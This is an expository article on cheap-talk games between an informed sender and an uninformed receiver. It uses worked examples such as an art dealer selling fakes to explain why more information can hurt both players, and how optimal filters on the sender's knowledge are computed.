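# Why more information can hurt: cheap talk between an informed sender and an uninformed receiver

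## Cheap talk, and why information never hurts a lone decision maker

In game theory, cheap talk is communication that doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff, can't be verified and binds nobody. In a cheap-talk game, a sender knows something about a fact that matters to both players, and a receiver has to act using only her message and what he already knows. Thomas Schelling observed in 1960 that such talk has different effects between people with common interests and people with opposed ones. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published what became the standard model of the cases in between. In these games, giving either player more information can leave both of them worse off. This is odd because a person deciding alone can never lose by learning something for free.

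### The rules of the game

Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz (2024), in *Optimal Information Design in Sender-Receiver Cheap Talk Interactions*, build the game from a handful of parts. There is a set of possible states (the state is the fact that matters), a set of actions for the receiver, a set of messages for the sender, and a payoff to each player for every pairing of a state with an action. Messages do not enter the payoffs, which is what makes the talk cheap. Last comes the prior, the probability of each state before anyone has learned anything, and both players know it. Play then runs in this order:

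1. A random draw from the prior fixes the state.
2. The sender sees a signal about the state. A fully informed sender sees the state itself.
3. She sends the receiver any message she likes.
4. He acts, and both collect the payoffs for that action in that state.

The filter, or information structure, is the rule that turns the state into the sender's signal. It may involve chance. Both players know the filter, but only the sender sees the signal. The receiver in this version is oblivious, meaning he knows the prior and the rules of the game but has no other information about the state.

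A small example introduces the remaining terms. A driver must choose between crossing a mountain pass and staying home. The prior is that the pass is open or closed with probability 1/2 each. Crossing an open pass is worth 1 to him, driving up to a closed one is worth −2, and staying home is worth 0. If he hears nothing, he stays home, because driving would give him ½ × 1 − ½ × 2 = −½ on average. Now suppose a friend who lives at the pass can see the road and calls him, and her payoffs from his trip are the same as his.

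Her strategy is a rule for what to say on each signal she might see, and his is a rule for what to do on each message he might hear. Either rule may include coin flips. In the obvious pair of strategies, she reports the truth and he drives only if she says "open". Neither can gain by departing from it alone, so it is an equilibrium, and it gives each of them ½. More exactly, *Lecture 4* of Wolitzky's lecture notes (2024) defines an equilibrium by three conditions. Every message the sender uses must be a best one for her, given how he will respond. Every action he takes must be best given what he then believes. And after any message she sometimes sends, his belief must follow from her strategy by Bayes' rule. Arieli and colleagues use the simpler Nash equilibrium, which puts no condition on what he believes after a message she never sends. The difference doesn't matter in cheap talk, because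 he can treat an unexpected message as if it were one of the usual ones, and then she has no reason to send it.

The game between the two friends has a second equilibrium, in which she says "lovely weather" whatever the road is like, and he ignores her and stays home. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, because he would ignore anything useful she said, and he can learn nothing about the road from what she does say. Game theorists call this babbling, and every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, however closely the players' interests agree.

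In some cases, babbling is the only equilibrium. This happens if the friend is replaced by an innkeeper at the top of the road who earns 1 whenever the driver comes up, whether or not the pass is open. If one message made him more likely to drive than another, she would send that message every time, and he would learn nothing from it. So every message she uses must make him equally likely to drive. He stays home when he has only his prior, so he also stays home whatever she says. Wolitzky lists this case, in which the sender always wants the same one of two actions, among those with no informative equilibrium.

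The innkeeper would do better if she had commitment, the power to bind herself in advance to a rule for what she will say. Suppose she could commit to saying "open" whenever the pass is open and half the time when it is closed. On hearing "open", the driver would put the chance of an open pass at 2/3, which makes driving and staying equally good for him. If he breaks the tie in her favour, he drives three times in four. Economists call this game Bayesian persuasion. In cheap talk she cannot commit, and once the pass is closed she wants to say "open" every time. The driver knows this, so he would not believe a promise to follow the rule. The receiver cannot commit in cheap talk either. If he could fix in advance how he would respond to each message, the game would be one of delegation, which also allows outcomes that cheap talk rules out.

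### Deciding alone

Now suppose the driver has no caller but can look at a roadside camera for free. If the camera is always right, he drives exactly when the pass is open, and his expected payoff rises from 0 to ½. If it is right 80% of the time in either state, there is a 20% chance that the pass is closed when the picture shows it open. Driving then has an expected payoff of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and since he sees such a picture half the time, the camera is worth 0.2 to him. A camera that is right only 60% of the time is worth nothing to him, because driving has an expected payoff of −0.2 even when the picture shows an open pass, so he stays home whatever it shows.

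None of these numbers can be negative, because the driver can ignore the screen and follow any plan he could have followed without the camera. The camera only adds plans to choose from, so his best plan with it is at least as good as his best plan without it.

The same reasoning ranks one source of information against another, but only if "more informative" has a meaning that does not depend on the decision maker. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, used a definition by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. An experiment is anything, such as the camera, that produces outcomes with probabilities that depend on the state. Given a list of actions and a loss for each action in each state, every plan for acting on an experiment's outcomes yields one expected loss per state. Experiment P is more informative than experiment Q if, for every such list, a person can attain with P any set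 of expected losses that she can attain with Q.

This is hard to check because there are infinitely many possible lists, but it is equivalent to a much simpler condition, that Q is a garbling of P. This means that someone who sees only the outcome of P, and not the state, could produce the outcomes of Q by merging or randomly mixing what she sees. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, writes this as Q = PM, where P and Q are tables with a row for each state and a column for each outcome, and M is the table of mixing probabilities. For example, if we reverse the 80% camera's picture at random one time in three, the result is right with probability 0.8 × ⅔ + 0.2 × ⅓ = 0.6. The 60% camera is therefore a garbling of the 80% one, and nobody should prefer it, whatever their plans.

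In 1951 Blackwell showed that an experiment is always at least as informative as its garblings, but he proved the converse only for two states. Sherman and Stein proved the converse for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof without that restriction.

Blackwell's ordering does not rank every pair of experiments. Suppose the alternative to the 80% camera is a roadside sensor that always reads "clear" when the pass is open and reads "clear" half the time when it is closed. Our driver prefers the camera, because a "clear" reading from the sensor leaves him exactly indifferent about trying the pass, so the sensor is worth nothing to him. A driver who gains 2 from an open pass and loses only 1 at a closed one prefers the sensor, which gives an expected payoff of 0.75 against 0.7 with the camera. The ordering ranks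 neither device above the other because neither is a garbling of the other. When game theorists say that a player has "more information", they usually mean the cases that the ordering does rank, and extra information can hurt even in those cases.

### Where the argument breaks

The driver's camera doesn't affect the road. Other people, however, react to what they think a person knows, so adding to her list of plans may change what they do.

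Taneva and Wiseman (2025), in *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design*, give an example in which nobody sends a message. A government agency wants a supplier of internet connectivity. It is equally likely to need either of two technical solutions, E or F, and it can publish a report that would let bidders work out which one it needs. A small company may invest in E, invest in F, or not invest. A large company, which will not build anything specially for the agency, bids high or low. In each cell below, the small company's payoff comes first.

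| Small company | Needs E, large bids high | Needs E, large bids low | Needs F, large bids high | Needs F, large bids low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invests in E | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| Does not invest | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Invests in F | 0, 0 | −2, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose first that the small company has not read the report and that the large company knows this. The small company then does worse on average by investing, whichever bid the large company makes. Investing gives it an average of 1.5 instead of 2 against a high bid, and −0.5 instead of 0 against a low bid. So the small company does not invest, the large one does best to bid high, and each gets 2.

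Now let both read the report. Whatever the large company bids, the small company does best to invest in the solution that the agency needs. The large company sees this coming and bids low, and each gets 1. Free and perfectly accurate information has halved the payoff of both bidders. (The agency, which wants low bids, is delighted.)

The small company cannot credibly promise to ignore the report after reading it. If the large company believed such a promise and bid high, the small company could get 3 by investing in the right solution, but only 2 by keeping its word. It would break the promise, and the large company knows this, so the large company bids low. The ignoring argument relies on a person being *able* to ignore what she knows. In a game she may also need others to believe that she will, and they have no reason to believe it when she would gain by using the information. Visible ignorance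 would help, for instance if the small company submitted its bid before the report came out.

Information acquired in secret therefore avoids the problem. If the small company reads the report while the large one is sure that it has not, the large company still bids high and the small one gets 3. Liu's *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games* analyzes the same three versions of a game and finds the same payoffs for one player: 2 when she is openly uninformed, 1 when she is openly informed, and 3 when she is informed and her opponent wrongly thinks she is not. The payoff of 3 depends on the opponent's mistake, though. If looking is free and unobservable, a sensible opponent assumes that the other side has looked, and the informed player gets 1 in both games.

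Neyman (1991) argued in *The Positive Value of Information* that the usual account compares equilibria of two different games, and that the proper comparison puts both situations inside one larger game. In that game, a player cannot end up worse off in equilibrium if only that player's information is refined. The bidding example is compatible with this result. The version that pays 2 and the version that pays 1 differ both in what the small company knows and in what the large company knows about the small company. The second difference causes all the damage, and Neyman's comparison holds the large company's knowledge fixed.

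How often open information does harm depends on the game, and theory rules out few possibilities. In *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, Bassan, Gossner and Zamir (1997) gave examples in which information helps everyone, only the player who gets it, only the player who doesn't, or nobody. The only class they found to be safe was zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and then only if the players share the same beliefs. In *Positive value of information in games*, Bassan, Gossner and colleagues later described a wider class in which every player benefits from more information. Blackwell's lone decision maker is a special case of this class.

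All of this assumes that players assign a single probability to each state and maximise expected payoff. Liu also considers players who hold a range of probabilities and choose the action with the best worst case. New information can widen such a player's range, and in Liu's example the player would rather not have it, even if her opponent would never find out that she had it.

### Comparing one game with another

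Whether a filter makes the players better or worse off can depend on when their payoffs are measured and in which equilibrium, so both must be specified. Payoffs are usually measured before the state is drawn, as an average over all possible states. A filter that raises this average can still lower payoffs in some states.

The choice of equilibrium matters more, because babbling is always available. When the sender babbles, the receiver acts on the prior, and how much she knew doesn't affect either player's payoff. Babbling is also the worst equilibrium for the receiver. In equilibrium he takes the sender's strategy as given, so her message, like the lone driver's camera, is an experiment whose outcome he can use or ignore, and no equilibrium can give him less than he would get by ignoring it. (The sender has no such guarantee, and Wolitzky describes senders who would be better off babbling.)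 All filters are therefore equally good if we judge them by the receiver's worst equilibrium.

So Arieli and colleagues compare filters by their best equilibria. Their receiver-optimal filter is the one that gives the receiver the highest payoff in his best equilibrium, and they define the sender-optimal filter the same way for her. This convention is optimistic, because the two players could settle into babbling and stay there.

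Under this convention, the friend at the pass is worth ½ to the driver if she sees the road, 0.2 if she sees only the 80% camera, and 0 if she sees only the 60% camera. A lone driver would get the same values from seeing this information himself, because he and the friend want the same thing. The innkeeper is worth nothing to him under any filter. Better information can hurt when the sender's interests only partly match the receiver's, as with an art dealer who cannot sell a genuine painting because she is too good at judging fakes.

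## A sale that fails because the seller knows too much

The art dealer example comes from the opening pages of Arieli and colleagues. She has one piece for sale, which is equally likely to be an original, a good fake that hardly anyone could tell from an original, or a poor fake that an expert would spot. The buyer, a collector, wants it only if it is an original. The dealer is happy to sell an original or a good fake, but not a poor fake, because she would probably lose her reputation over it later. Both get 0 if there is no sale, and the following payoffs if there is one.

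| Piece | Seller | Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 |
| Good fake | 1 | −5 |
| Poor fake | −5 | −5 |

The buyer is oblivious, so he has only the prior and her word to go on.

### From no knowledge to full knowledge

Suppose first that the seller can tell all three types apart, and that some message makes a sale more likely than another. She will send the most promising message when she has an original, and also when she has a good fake, since a sale is worth 1 to her either way. With a poor fake she will send the least promising one. A buyer who hears the promising message is therefore equally likely to be looking at an original or a good fake, and buying gives him (1 − 5)/2 = −2 on average. He refuses, so the message wasn't promising after all. (Using several promising messages doesn't help her, because the average over all of them is still −2, and he would refuse after at least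 one.)

The other possibility is that he buys with the same probability whatever she says. Buying gives him an average of (1 − 5 − 5)/3 = −3 over the three types, so he never buys, not even an original, and both players get 0.

If the seller has no eye for art, she still knows from her source whether the piece is an original, but she can't tell a good fake from a poor one. Selling a fake would give her 1 or −5 with equal probability, which is −2 on average, so she no longer wants to sell fakes. She says "original" only when it is true, the buyer believes her, and each of them gets 1 a third of the time, or 1/3 on average. The buyer could not do better with any adviser, because he gets every original and no fakes. Compared with the expert's case, both gain 1 when the piece is an original and still get 0 otherwise, so neither is worse off in any state.

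If she loses her source as well, she has nothing to tell him, and both get 0. Each player's payoff is therefore 0 when she knows nothing, 1/3 when she has only her source, and 0 when she knows everything.

Whether a sale happens also depends on which types the seller can tell apart. With three types there are five possibilities, and only one leads to a sale.

| What the seller can tell | What she wants to sell | Buyer's average payoff from buying it | Payoff to each |
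|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | – | 0 |
| Originals from fakes | Originals | 1 | 1/3 |
| Poor fakes from the rest | Originals and good fakes | −2 | 0 |
| Good fakes from the rest | Good fakes | −5 | 0 |
| All three types | Originals and good fakes | −2 | 0 |

The third row has a seller with an expert eye but no source. She knows something different from the seller in the second row, but no more, and her information benefits neither player.

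### Changing the numbers

Both players want the seller to know less in this example, but that depends on how much the buyer loses on a good fake. Suppose he loses 0.5 instead of 5. The fully informed seller still recommends both originals and good fakes, but the buyer now gets (1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25 on average by following her recommendation, so he buys. She makes a sale two times in three and gets 2/3, while he gets (1 − 0.5)/3 = 1/6. If she knows only whether the piece is an original, each gets 1/3 as before, so the buyer still prefers that she know less, but she now prefers to be fully informed.

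If the cost is above 1, an all-knowing seller can't sell anything, and both players prefer the filter. If it is between 0 and 1, she can sell good fakes along with originals, and only the buyer prefers the filter.

Hiding the quality of fakes from the seller also works only if she loses enough by selling a poor one. If she lost only 0.5, selling a fake of unknown quality would gain her (1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25 on average, so she would want to sell every piece she had.

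A receiver can gain a lot from a filter that the sender dislikes. *Receiver-Oriented Cheap Talk Design* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2024), an earlier version of the same paper, shows this with four equally likely states and two actions, here called "left" and "right". Each player gets 1 if the receiver takes the action that player wants in that state, and 0 otherwise.

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
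|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender wants | left | right | right | left |
| Receiver wants | left | left | right | right |

A fully informed sender recommends left in states 1 and 4, but the receiver wants left in only one of them. Her advice is no better than a coin toss, so he gets 1/2 whether or not he follows it, and she gets 1 if he does. If she instead learns only whether the state is one of the first two or one of the last two, either action gives her 1/2 on average, so she has no reason to mislead him. If she then reports what she knows, he gets 1 in every state, twice what he gets when she is fully informed, while her best payoff falls from 1 to 1/2.

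Unlike the art example, this version relies on the sender telling the truth when she is indifferent. But her indifference isn't essential, because if her payoffs were slightly different, a slightly different filter would still give the receiver almost 1.

### Follow her or ignore her

In all these examples, the buyer either follows the seller's recommendation or ignores it. Arieli and colleagues prove that when the buyer has only two actions, one of these two arrangements is the best equilibrium for both players, whatever the filter.

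To see why, fix a filter and take any equilibrium. The argument works for any two actions, here called "buy" and "refuse". After each message, the buyer buys with some probability. Let H be the highest of these probabilities and L the lowest. When her signal makes her want a sale, the seller sends only messages that lead to H, because she would gain by switching to one of these from any other message. When her signal makes her want no sale, she sends only messages that lead to L. If she doesn't care whether a sale happens, she may send any message.

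If H and L are equal, the buyer behaves the same way after every message, which amounts to ignoring the seller. He gets what he would get by acting on the prior. The seller gets at most what she would get if he acted on the prior and broke any tie in her favour.

If H is greater than L, he buys at least sometimes after an H message, so buying must be at least as good for him as refusing. In the same way, refusing must be at least as good after an L message. We can now improve the equilibrium in two steps:

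1. Let him always buy after an H message and always refuse after an L message. This costs him nothing, because if he wasn't doing so already, he was indifferent. She gets the action she wants at least as often as before.
2. Whenever she is indifferent between the actions, let her recommend the one that is better for him. This can only help him, and it makes no difference to her.

The result is that she names the action she prefers, with ties going his way, and he takes it.

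We still have to check that the buyer is willing to follow the recommendations. By a lemma in *Limiting Sender's Information in Bayesian Persuasion* (Ichihashi, 2019), a player with two actions is willing to follow recommendations exactly when following them gives him, on average, at least as much as either action would if he always took it. Suppose that always refusing is better for the buyer than always buying. Following differs from always refusing only when he hears "buy", so if following gives him at least as much, he is willing to buy then. He is also willing to refuse on hearing "refuse", because if he preferred to buy even then, always buying would be better than always refusing. The equilibrium we started from gave him at least as much as ignoring the seller, and neither step lowered his payoff, so he is willing to follow.

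That is Proposition 1 of the paper. Proposition 2 gives a test for which arrangement applies. If the buyer is willing to follow her recommendations, following is the best equilibrium, because it gives her the action she wants on every signal and him at least what he would get by ignoring her. If he isn't willing, the only remaining arrangement is for him to ignore her. In the art example, following an all-knowing seller would give him (1 − 5)/3 = −4/3 on average, less than the 0 he gets by ignoring her, so he ignores her. If he loses only 0.5 on a good fake, following gives him 1/6 on average, so he follows.

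In *Statistical Decision Theory Requiring Incentives for Information Transfer*, Green (1982) proved a similar result for a receiver who can commit. With two actions and two states, such a receiver can do no better than either letting the sender choose the action or ignoring her.

By Proposition 3, a filter that gives the sender more than she would get with full information cannot leave the receiver worse off. If he were willing to follow a fully informed sender, she would get her preferred action in every state, and no filter could improve on that. (The printed proof has "receiver" here where it should have "sender".) So if a filter helps her, he must ignore her when she is fully informed. Ignoring her gives both players the same payoffs under every filter, so she can gain only if he follows her under the new one, which he does only if it gives him at least as much as ignoring her.

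The buyer's gain can be zero. Suppose the art seller's source wrongly describes one good fake in five as an original, and she can't tell which ones. When she says "original", the buyer breaks even on average, so he is willing to buy. She gets 1/3 + 1/15 = 0.4, which is more than she gets with the accurate source. He gets 0, the same as when she knew everything.

The same proof works if we start from any filter and garble it, because a sender who sees more can pick her preferred action at least as well as one who sees less. So with two actions, a sender can gain from knowing less only when she knows so much that the receiver ignores her advice. The reverse of Proposition 3 is false, since a filter that helps the receiver may hurt the sender, as it does when a good fake costs 0.5.

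### How the extra knowledge does its damage

A seller who knows only whether the piece is an original and a seller who knows everything give different recommendations only when the piece is a good fake. The first says "refuse" and the second says "buy". If the buyer follows the second seller instead of the first, he loses 5 a third of the time, or 5/3 on average, and his average payoff falls from 1/3 to −4/3. He can get 0 by ignoring the fully informed seller, so he does, and she cannot sell even her originals.

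If he loses only 0.5 on a good fake, the same change lowers his average gain by 1/6, to 1/6. That is still better than nothing, so he keeps listening. The extra knowledge hurts him in both cases. It hurts the seller only when it lowers his gain by more than her advice was worth to him before, because he then stops listening.

Telling good fakes from poor ones is useful only to the seller, because she wants to sell the good ones but not the poor ones, while the buyer wants neither. If she can tell them apart, she gains from selling the good fakes at his expense. He can't refuse them without also refusing originals, because she describes both in the same way. If she can't tell them apart, any fake she sells might ruin her reputation, so she, like the buyer, wants only originals to be sold.

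The filter in the four-state example works the same way. It hides the difference between states 1 and 2, where the receiver wants the same action but the sender wants different ones, and likewise between states 3 and 4. If the sender wanted the same action in every state, the filter would have no such difference to hide. Ichihashi shows that limiting the sender's information then cannot help the receiver, at least when there are two actions and the sender can commit.

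The art example would also change if the seller could commit. A fully informed seller could promise to say "original" for every original and for one good fake in five. If the buyer could rely on this promise, he would break even and buy, and she would get 0.4, more than the 1/3 she gets when she knows only whether the piece is an original. More information never hurts a sender who can commit, because she can promise to disclose no more than a filter would have shown her. In Ichihashi's own example, there are three equally likely states, in which selling gives the sender 1, 1 and −1 and the receiver 1, −1 and −1. With full information the sender gets 2/3 and the receiver 0. If the sender can learn only whether the first state holds, each gets 1/3. In Ichihashi's game, limiting the sender's information can help the receiver but never the sender. In cheap talk it can help the sender because,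 like the innkeeper, she can't make a promise that the receiver would believe.

The buyer would gain nothing by committing in advance to a response for each message. The all-knowing seller would still choose the same message for a good fake as for an original, and the buyer would lose 2 on average each time he bought. A trusted mediator would not help either. Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz (2023) found in *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* that, with two actions, a mediator cannot give either player more than they could get by talking for as long as they liked.

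Extra knowledge can do harm even when the sender doesn't learn the state exactly. Green gives an example with two equally likely states. Action 1 gives the sender 4 and the receiver 2 in state 1, and gives both nothing in state 2. Action 2 gives the sender 2 and the receiver 4 in state 2, and gives both nothing in state 1. The sender sees one of two equally likely signals, which put the probability of state 1 at either 3/4 or 1/4. Both players prefer action 1 after the first signal and action 2 after the second, so the sender can tell the receiver what she saw, and he gets 9/4 on average.

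Now suppose her information improves because the second signal is split into two equally likely signals. From one she learns that the state is certainly 2, and from the other that the two states are equally likely. When the states are equally likely, action 1 gives her 2 and him 1, while action 2 gives her 1 and him 2, so she recommends action 1. Before the split, she recommended action 2 in this case because she couldn't tell it apart from the one in which state 2 was certain. The change lowers his payoff by 1 a quarter of the time, so his expected payoff from following her falls from 9/4 to 2. He could get 2 by choosing action 2 without her advice, so her better information has made her advice worthless to him. If he still follows it, her own expected payoff rises from 9/4 to 5/2.

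Green and Stokey (2007), in *A two-person game of information transmission*, studied a related game in which the two players may also disagree about the prior. They too found that better information may not make the players better off, and they gave conditions under which it does.

With more than two actions, the receiver has options besides following or ignoring the sender's advice. In a published comment on Green's paper, the economist Andrew Postlewaite described a game with four states and four actions, again with a receiver who can commit. At first the sender knows only which of two pairs of states she is in, and for each pair the players agree on the best action. If she learns the exact state, their interests in those two actions become completely opposed, because whenever one player gains from one of the actions, the other gets nothing from it. The receiver can no longer use her advice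 about those actions. He can still commit to choosing between the other two on her advice, and she will report honestly because in each state they agree on which of those is better. But both end up with less than when she knew only the pair.

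## Computing the best limit on what the sender knows

The art example has only three types of piece, so a table with five rows was enough to find the filter that works. Ten types can be grouped in 115,975 ways, and a filter may also use chance, like the source that wrongly describes one good fake in five as an original. Nobody could check every filter one by one. But when the receiver has only two actions, Arieli and colleagues give a quick way to compute the best filter.

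Chance is essential in this variant of the example. The three types are again equally likely, but a good fake costs the buyer less than before, and a poor fake costs the seller much less.

| Piece | Seller | Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 |
| Good fake | 1 | −1.5 |
| Poor fake | −0.5 | −5 |

A seller who knows everything recommends originals and good fakes. Following her would give the buyer (1 − 1.5)/3 = −1/6 on average, so he ignores her and both get 0. Hiding the quality of fakes from her doesn't help this time, because a fake of unknown quality is worth (1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25 to her. She therefore recommends every piece, and he ignores her again. The other groupings fail too, but some filters that use chance succeed.

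### Two signals are enough

If the buyer follows the seller's recommendations, a signal matters only through the action she prefers when she sees it. We can merge all the signals on which she prefers a sale into a single signal, "buy", and all the others into "refuse". She wanted a sale on every signal merged into "buy", so she still wants one when she can't tell them apart. The buyer hears the same recommendations in the same situations as before, so he is still willing to follow them, and nobody's payoff changes.

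A filter is now a list with one number x for each state, the probability that the signal is "buy" in that state. Each state has a prior probability p, and a sale in that state gives the seller a gain of s and the buyer a gain of r. If the seller reports her signal and the buyer follows it, her expected payoff is the sum of p·s·x over all states, and his is the sum of p·r·x.

We can test whether the seller is willing to report honestly in the same way we tested whether the buyer is willing to follow recommendations. She must get at least 0, her payoff if he never bought, or she would say "refuse" on seeing "buy". She must also get at least the sum of p·s, her payoff if he always bought, or she would say "buy" on seeing "refuse". So a filter works if each player does at least as well with it as when the buyer always buys, and at least as well as when he never buys.

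In the variant, always selling would give the seller (1 + 1 − 0.5)/3 = 1/2, so a filter has to give her at least 1/2. A filter that shows her only whether the piece is an original fails because it would give her 1/3. A filter also has to give the buyer at least 0, his payoff from never buying.

### Conceding the cheapest states first

The buyer's best filter maximises the sum of p·r·x, subject to the seller getting at least her minimum and every x lying between 0 and 1. This is a linear program because the goal and the constraints use only weighted sums of the x's. We can leave the buyer's minimum out of the search and check it at the end, because if his best filter doesn't reach it, no other filter will.

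If the seller's minimum didn't matter, the filter would show "buy" in every state where the buyer gains from a sale and "refuse" in all the others. Sometimes she accepts this. In the four-state example, where the filter tells her only which pair of states she is in, she gets exactly her minimum of 1/2. If she would get less than her minimum, the filter must concede some states to her by showing the action she wants instead of the one he wants. Conceding a state lowers his payoff by p times the size of r and raises hers by p times the size of s. The p cancels, so he loses the size of r divided by the size of s for each unit she gains. To reach her minimum with the smallest loss to him, the filter concedes the states with the lowest ratio first.

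The whole procedure is as follows.

1. In each state where the players want the same action, show that action.
2. In each state of conflict, show the action that the receiver wants. If this gives the sender her minimum, go to step 5.
3. Sort the states of conflict by the receiver's stake divided by the sender's, lowest first.
4. Go down the list, switching each state to the action that the sender wants, until she has her minimum. If switching the last state completely would give her more than that, switch it only with the probability that gives her exactly the minimum.
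5. Check that the receiver does at least as well as he would by ignoring her. If he doesn't, no filter can make her advice worth following.

Step 4 always ends, because a sender who gets her way in every state gets at least her minimum payoff. Sorting k states takes a number of operations roughly proportional to k log k. Everything else takes one pass through the list if we keep a running total of her payoff, so the whole procedure runs in O(k log k) time.

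The procedure uses chance in at most one state. Suppose a filter used it in two states of conflict, and he lost less per unit of her gain by conceding the first than by conceding the second. We could concede a little more of the first state and a little less of the second, keeping her payoff the same and raising his, so the filter wasn't his best. If the losses per unit are equal, the same exchange leaves his payoff unchanged, and we can continue it until one of the two states no longer needs chance.

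In the variant, the players disagree only about good fakes. If the filter shows "buy" only for originals, the seller gets 1/3, which is 1/6 less than her minimum. Showing "buy" for all the good fakes too would add 1/3, so the filter shows it for half of them. The seller then gets 1/2, and the buyer gets 1/3 − ½ × 1.5/3 = 1/12. When the seller sees "refuse", the piece is twice as likely to be a poor fake as a good one. Selling it would give her (1 − 2 × 0.5)/3 = 0 on average, so she has no reason to lie.

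When there are several states of conflict, the order in which we concede them matters. Suppose that the dealer also handles heavily restored originals, which give her 2 and the buyer −1, and that an original is now worth 3 to him. The four types are equally likely, so we count payoffs over four pieces, one of each type. Always selling would give her 1 + 2 + 1 − 0.5 = 3.5, and selling only the original gives her 1. For each unit the dealer gains, the buyer loses 0.5 on a restored piece and 1.5 on a good fake. We therefore concede all the restored pieces first, which brings her to 3, and then half the good fakes, which brings her to 3.5. The buyer keeps 3 − 1 − 0.75 = 1.25. Starting with the good fakes would mean conceding all of them and three quarters of the restored pieces, which would leave him with 0.75. He would get 0.5 from a fully informed dealer.

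### The seller's best filter

To find the best filter for the seller, we swap the players' roles. We start by giving her what she wants in every state, then concede states to the buyer until he is willing to follow her advice. We first concede the states where her stake is smallest relative to his.

In the variant, selling all originals and all good fakes gives the buyer an expected payoff of −1/6. He breaks even when the filter labels two thirds of the good fakes "buy", because 1/3 − ⅔ × 1.5/3 = 0. The seller's expected payoff is then (1 + ⅔)/3 = 5/9.

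| Good fakes shown as "buy" | What happens | Seller | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | She recommends every piece and he ignores her | 0 | 0 |
| Half | He follows her (his best filter) | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| Two thirds | He follows her (her best filter) | 5/9 | 0 |
| All | He ignores her | 0 | 0 |

Any share between one half and two thirds also works. The sender wants to sell everything if the share is below one half, and the receiver loses by listening if it is above two thirds.

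In the original art example, the seller's best filter is the inaccurate source described earlier, which gives her 2/5 and the buyer 0.

### A substitute for commitment

In the original example, the seller also gets 2/5 under Bayesian persuasion, where she knows everything and can commit to a rule for her reports. With two actions, finding the best persuasion rule and finding the best filter both mean choosing the probability x of a "buy" report in each state. Both maximise the sum of p·s·x, subject to the receiver being willing to follow the report. A filter must also give the sender at least her minimum, because she has to want to report what she sees. This minimum applies to the same payoff that she is maximising. If the best persuasion rule gives her at least the minimum, it therefore also works as a filter, and she gets the full persuasion payoff. If it gives her less, so does every filter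 that the receiver would follow, and he ignores her whatever she knows.

A filter doesn't help the innkeeper who wants the driver to come whatever the road is like, because persuasion gives her only 3/4 and she would get 1 if he always drove. In the variant of the art example, a filter works because persuasion gives the seller 5/9 and always selling gives her 1/2. If we lower her loss on a poor fake from 5 to 0.5 in the original example, always selling gives her 1/2 while persuasion still gives 2/5, so no filter works, even one that uses chance. Filters stop working when the loss falls to 0.8, where always selling and persuasion both give her 2/5.

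A filter can replace commitment because it makes the random choice before the seller sees anything. If she knew everything and planned to sell one good fake in five, she would end up selling the other four too. With the filter choosing, she sees only "buy" or "refuse" and can't tell which of the pieces marked "refuse" are good fakes.

Kamenica and Lin (2025), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, show that this need for chance makes commitment valuable. For almost all payoffs and finitely many actions, a fully informed sender gains from commitment exactly when her best rule uses chance. Suppose it doesn't, so each message stands for a definite set of states, and the receiver strictly prefers one action after each message. If in some state she preferred the action that follows a different message, she could improve her rule by sending that message there with a small probability.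 Because his preferences are strict, he would still respond the same way. But the rule is already her best, so there is no such state, and she would follow the rule without commitment. With two actions and many states, commitment is worthless to her in about a quarter of games with randomly drawn payoffs.

Payments can replace a filter, even where filters fail. In *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026), the sender knows the state when she speaks, but has committed in advance to payments that depend on the state and the action, which a third party verifies afterwards. She announces a lottery over payment schemes and privately learns which one applies. In the original art example, she could announce that with probability 4/5 she will have to burn 2 if she sells a good fake, and that otherwise she will burn nothing. She then recommends exactly one good fake in five,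 the buyer breaks even, and she never burns any money. Geffner proves that such lotteries give the sender her full persuasion payoff for any finite number of actions. They would help the innkeeper too. With two actions, the best lottery needs at most two schemes, which differ in only one state, and finding it also takes O(k log k) time.

### When the receiver does the persuading

Ichihashi found a matching result for the receiver. In Ichihashi's game, someone first limits what the sender can learn, and the sender then commits to how she will report it. The result uses a "flipped game", in which the receiver knows the state and commits to a rule for what to tell the sender, who then chooses the action. When there are only two actions and limiting the sender's information helps the receiver, the best limit for him is to let her see exactly what he would tell her in the flipped game.

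The procedure for finding the buyer's best filter solves this flipped game. It maximises his payoff while ensuring that the sender would choose the action the signal names. He therefore gets the same payoff from the best filter whether or not she can commit. A sender with commitment leaves him with no more than he would get by ignoring her, unless he is happy to take her preferred action in every state. If he is, he gets the same payoff from a sender without commitment.

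In one of Ichihashi's examples, a product is worth between −3 and 2 to a consumer after he pays for it, with all values equally likely. The seller's gain from a sale is always 2 more than the consumer's. A fully informed seller recommends the product whenever its value is above −2. The consumer breaks even on average by following her, and she gets 8/5. They disagree about values between −2 and 0. At a value of −0.5, the consumer loses 0.5 from a sale and the seller gains 1.5, so he loses 1/3 as much as she gains. At −1.5, he loses 3 times as much as she gains. The filter therefore allows sales at values from 0 down to −1 as well as above 0, stopping where the seller's average payoff reaches 3/2, the amount she would get by always selling. If she learns only whether the value is above −1, the consumer gets 3/10. He would get 2/5 if she sold only at values above 0. But if she knew only whether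 the value was above 0, she would want to sell below it too, since the average value there is −1.5 and a sale would still give her 0.5.

### Asking more than one sender

A second adviser can make a filter unnecessary. Suppose that in the variant, two dealers with the same payoffs both know exactly what the piece is. The buyer buys only if both say "original", and they say it only when it is true. This is an equilibrium because, although each dealer would like to sell a good fake, neither can do so alone. It gives the buyer 1/3, the most he could get, compared with 1/12 from one dealer under his best filter.

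Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz (2022), in *Mediated Cheap Talk Design (with proofs)*, studied two fully informed senders who communicate through a mediator. Their later work on filters uses the result that, with two actions, the receiver's best equilibrium is always one of six:

- always buy
- never buy
- follow the first sender
- follow the second sender
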